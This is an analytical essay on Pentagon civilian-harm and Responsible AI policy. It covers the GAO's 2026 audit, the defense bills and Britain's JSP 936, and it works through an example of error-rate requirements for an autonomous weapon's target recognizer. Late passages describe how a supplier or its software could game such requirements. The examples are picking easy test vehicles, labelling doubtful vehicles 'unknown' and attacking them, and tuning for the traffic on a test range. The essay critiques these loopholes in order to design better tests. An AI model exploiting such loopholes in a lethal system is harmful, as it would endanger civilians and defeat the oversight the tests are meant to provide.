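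Little of this infrastructure remains. In March 2025 officials told staff that the center and the Pentagon's civilian harm policy office would close, The Spokesman-Review reported. The center survived, but it had 9 staff by the end of the 2025 fiscal year (Department of War, 2026), down from 40 in January (The Intercept, 2026). The department also cut or ended civilian harm posts and programs at the commands, although some commanders kept part of their staff. According to The Intercept, the center scrapped a database of civilian harm records and is developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments.

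Soon after he took office, Hegseth asked top commanders about cutting the civilian-protection program. Senior officers advised him to keep it, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). The article also reports that American forces have since killed hundreds of noncombatants, and that the reaction may lead the Pentagon to partly restore the program.

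In May 2026 the department's inspector general published an evaluation of the plan's implementation (DoD OIG (2026)). According to The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026), the evaluation found that the department had not fully implemented any of the required measures. The cuts don't explain all of this, since many of the findings match earlier research on the plan's implementation under President Biden, as Just Security points out.

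Just Security also reports that the department's policy office and the Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, asked Hegseth to eliminate the center and rescind both the plan and the instruction. The instruction was apparently still in force in June 2026, since the center's annual report lists it among its governing guidance. The center has stronger protection because Congress established it by law, but that law doesn't keep it adequately staffed. Lawfare connects the retreat with strikes such as the one on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, including 120 children. It is uncertain whether the full plan would have prevented that strike, though the red teams were meant to do something close to checking old targeting data.

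### From ethical principles to requirements

The department adopted five ethical principles in February 2020, requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. None mentions civilians. The closest is governability, which requires engineers to build AI that can "detect and avoid unintended consequences" and that people can switch off if it does not behave as intended.

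A tester can't check a principle until someone turns it into a requirement. If the principle is that a drone should switch off on command and avoid unintended consequences, the first part is easy to write as a requirement: "The drone shall abandon its attack within 2 seconds of a stop command in at least 99 of 100 trials." The second part is harder because the drafter first has to name the consequences, such as attacking a bus, and set a limit on how often they may occur.

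The Defense Department planned to address civilian harm in requirements through its Responsible AI policy. In May 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks set six "tenets" for Responsible AI. One of them, requirements validation, was meant to incorporate responsible AI into all applicable requirements, including those the Joint Requirements Oversight Council approved. A 2022 plan, the Pathway, divided the tenets into 64 lines of effort. But since August 2025 the council has largely stopped validating the services' requirements, so the process Hicks named for this tenet is now little used.

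DARPA's ASIMOV program (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), which began in 2024, aims to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. Its contractors build benchmarks and simulated scenarios, not weapons. One contractor, CoVar, proposed to describe each scenario and the commander's intent as a network of linked facts and to calculate a difficulty score from it. A tank parked beside an ambulance on a busy road should score much higher than a lone tank in an empty desert.

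A score for scenario difficulty could help testers choose scenarios, and it might stop a supplier from demonstrating a weapon only in easy ones. But someone has to decide what makes a scenario difficult. If the score depends mainly on the commander's intent, the presence of bystanders will raise it only as much as the imagined commander cares about them.

### The October 2026 audit

On October 14, 2026, GAO, Congress's audit agency, reported on the department's progress. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, covers ten parts of the department, each answering questions about one AI project. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the ten parts were the department's five services, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, two intelligence agencies and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The projects included automatic target recognition. Ten projects out of at least 378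 are too few to represent the department, and GAO warns against generalizing from them.

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the answers from a survey in the summer of 2025:

| Question about the project | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do any of its requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | 4 of 10 said none did |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | 6 yes, 4 no |
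| Will anyone monitor its outputs continuously once it is in use? | 7 yes, 3 didn't know |
| Has the component set up an oversight body in its guidance, or begun to? | 9 of 10 had |

Oversight bodies were much more common than requirements. A component can set up a committee without changing any project, whereas a new requirement costs a supplier money, and the product can fail to meet it. It is unclear whether the target recognition project was one of the four without a matching requirement. Even a matching requirement might not help bystanders, because it can satisfy the tenets by making the software reliable for its users.

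The office in charge of the work had filled 3 of its 10 authorized positions by February 2026, and its officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. Of the 64 lines of effort, 29 were still incomplete in April. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. Bot Mutiny reports that Marines could not use the Responsible AI tools on classified networks and that the Air Force could not see enough of its suppliers' proprietary models.

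GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and act on staffing, and the department agreed to both. Neither step would require a project to have a limit on civilian harm.

*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes Owen Daniels of Georgetown University as saying that "Responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". This argument is probably the best way to persuade officers to pay for testing, and it is often true. But the two differ in cases like the recognizer on the busy road, where the tuning that finds the most military vehicles also mislabels the most civilian ones.

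Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 changed what "Responsible AI" covers. GAO explains that the term now means using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A program manager could remove a supplier's restriction and cite the removal as progress on Responsible AI.

### Congress and the defense bill for 2027

Congress has mostly asked for information. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) lists several such provisions in the annual defense authorization acts. The Defense Department must brief Congress within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09 and report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Since the fiscal 2026 act, it must also notify Congress in writing within 30 days of waiving the directive's senior review. It must give its reasons, describe the weapon and state how long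 the waiver will last. The notice itself must be unclassified. These notices should eventually make it easier to tell whether weapons skip the review.

The same act requires standards for AI performance and testing, but Congress left the figures to the department. Basumallik and colleagues find this understandable, because a figure in a statute can go out of date and is hard to change. They are more critical of the scope. The department must assess only "major" systems, meaning those with at least 500 users a year, which could exclude a recognizer inside a missile however many people it endangers. The first assessments are not due until January 2028.

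The bill for fiscal 2027 could go further. The version that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would put the directive's review process into law. As Liang describes it, the committee's version would also require weapons to let people intervene in or end an attack, and to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. An incident repository would track failures, unintended behavior and near misses, such as a missile that flew at a bus and missed, and people drafting later requirements could use those records.

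The independent test office would have to confirm that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. The Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two thirds. Michael Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress had an opportunity to protect the human role in decisions to use force, but the committee's text doesn't define "appropriate levels of human judgment."

Senator Adam Schiff's separate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, is more specific about design. It would also apply to semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend or rank targets. If a drone lost its communications link, it could attack only targets that a person had already selected. The bill's definition of an unintended engagement restores wording that the department dropped in 2023. It covers force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that nobody meant to target, so the damaged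 substation beside a tank would count again.

The design section of Schiff's bill contains no error rate, but one clause might force engineers to choose one. A weapon would have to get a commander's review before "taking actions likely to result in unintended engagement". Software can follow that rule only if it estimates the chance of a mistake and compares it with a cutoff, which the bill as written could leave to a programmer. If "likely" means more than 50 percent, a weapon could attack a vehicle that has a 40 percent chance of being a bus without any review. With a 5 percent cutoff, it would need review far more often.

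None of this was law by early December, when the Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were still considering additions on chip exports. The full House had passed its version of the defense bill by mid-October, but the Senate's was still the committee's text (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The House committee's version, approved in June, is less demanding on autonomy. It would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when updating the directive, but leaves most of the details to the department.

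### The British approach

In 2022 Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) published five ethical principles for AI. The first, human-centricity, requires project teams to consider how military AI affects people, "whether they are MOD personnel, civilians, or targets of military action". None of the American principles is this broad, and neither is the force protection parameter.

JSP 936 (*Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*), a rulebook published in November 2024, turns the principles into duties. Teams must assess ethical risks from the start of a project, keep the assessment current, and refer serious risks to more senior people. Each main part of the ministry has a senior officer for responsible AI. The rules cover AI in general, so they apply to software that only recommends targets, most of which falls outside Directive 3000.09.

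JSP 936 sets no limit on how many civilian vehicles a recognizer may mislabel. A team could record the danger to bus passengers, describe some measures against it and go ahead. The team must consider the passengers, which an American drafter doesn't have to do, but two teams could reach very different answers. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report by the Ministry of Defence's senior officers, assesses how mature the ministry's practices are and leaves AI's wider impacts to other work. It can therefore show whether teams follow the procedure, but not whether their weapons endanger fewer people.

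### One requirement written three ways

An invented requirement for an autonomous weapon shows what a number might look like:

> The weapon shall declare as targets at least 90 percent of the military vehicles that pass its sensor.

Suppose engineers can tune its recognizer in three ways. On the busy road, where 10 military and 990 civilian vehicles pass in a day, the averages are:

| Tuning | Military vehicles declared | Civilian vehicles declared | Share of civilian vehicles declared |
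|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 9.5 | 19.8 | 2 percent |
| Middle | 9.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 percent |
| Cautious | 8.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 percent |

The eager and middle tunings meet the requirement. The cautious one fails. If the service ranks bidders by detection, the eager one wins.

A drafter could add a limit:

> The weapon shall declare no more than 0.5 percent of civilian vehicles as targets. If a design cannot meet both figures, this one takes precedence.

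The middle tuning meets both figures exactly but would almost certainly fail a test. Suppose testers drive 2,000 civilian vehicles past the weapon and allow 4 mistakes, so that a pass gives a little over 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 0.5 percent. The middle tuning makes 10 mistakes on average and has about a 3 percent chance of passing. The cautious tuning makes 2 on average and passes about 95 percent of the time. A sensible supplier would therefore aim well below the limit and accept somewhat lower detection, and the service should expect to give up its 90 percent threshold unless the technology improves.

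A supplier could make the limit easier to meet by choosing vehicles that are easy to tell from tanks, such as 2,000 small red hatchbacks, instead of a mixture that includes cranes and flatbed trucks. If the requirement counts only labels and not attacks, the software could also label a doubtful vehicle "unknown" and attack it without breaching the limit. Because the limit counts vehicles rather than people, a bus with 40 passengers counts the same as an empty van.

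The second version puts a price on mistakes:

> The supplier shall tune the weapon to maximize a score that adds 1 point for each military vehicle declared and subtracts k points for each civilian vehicle declared.

Even a small weight k on civilian vehicles changes which tuning scores best. On the busy road, the middle tuning beats the eager one when k exceeds about 0.03, and the cautious tuning beats the middle one when k exceeds about 0.25. An official who thinks a civilian vehicle matters at least a quarter as much as a military one should therefore want the cautious tuning, which would find 8 military vehicles instead of the eager tuning's 9.5.

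Testers can check the score, but not whether k is right. The score is also easy to game through the traffic. With k set at 1, the ranking on the busy road is the reverse of the ranking on a test range where half of 1,000 vehicles are military:

| Tuning | Score on the busy road | Score on the test range |
|---|---|---|
| Eager | −10.3 | 465 |
| Middle | 4.1 | 447.5 |
| Cautious | 7.0 | 399.5 |

A supplier who persuades the service to score the weapon on the range can deliver the eager tuning in good faith, because the cautious tuning would score better there only if k exceeded 25. The drafter therefore has to specify the mix of traffic too, as with a precision requirement.

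The third version describes a test:

> Ordinary troops shall operate the weapon for a day beside a road carrying 10 military and 990 civilian vehicles, including buses, ambulances and farm machinery. Some civilian vehicles shall pass close to military ones. Testers shall record every vehicle the weapon would have attacked. The weapon fails the test if more than 5 of them are civilian.

This can expose problems that a count of separate vehicles misses, such as the system transferring a tank's label to a bus that overtakes it. It also tests whether a soldier notices the mistake in time. The troops would use dummy warheads, and the civilian vehicles would need remote control or careful safety rules, so this version would be the most expensive of the three to verify.

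Cutting the cost of the test can make its results unreliable. With only 50 civilian vehicles, the eager tuning has about a 36 percent chance of making no mistakes. Driving the same 50 past twenty times gives nearly the right number, but a recognizer that handles those 50 well might still fail on a model of bus that isn't among them. Suppliers might train their software on the test road if they know where it is, and troops who know testers are counting buses may be more careful than in combat. Testers can change the road and the vehicles each time, though a supplier who fails may then complain that the test was unfair.

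A service could use all three. Engineers would train or tune the software with the penalty for civilian harm, the contract would set the limit, and the test office would run the scenario before troops received the weapon. Moving from the eager to the cautious tuning would spare about 19 civilian vehicles a day on this road and miss between one and two more military ones. An officer could object that a missed rocket launcher may later hit a town. If that is likely, the calculation should also include the people in the town, and the service might reasonably choose the middle tuning.
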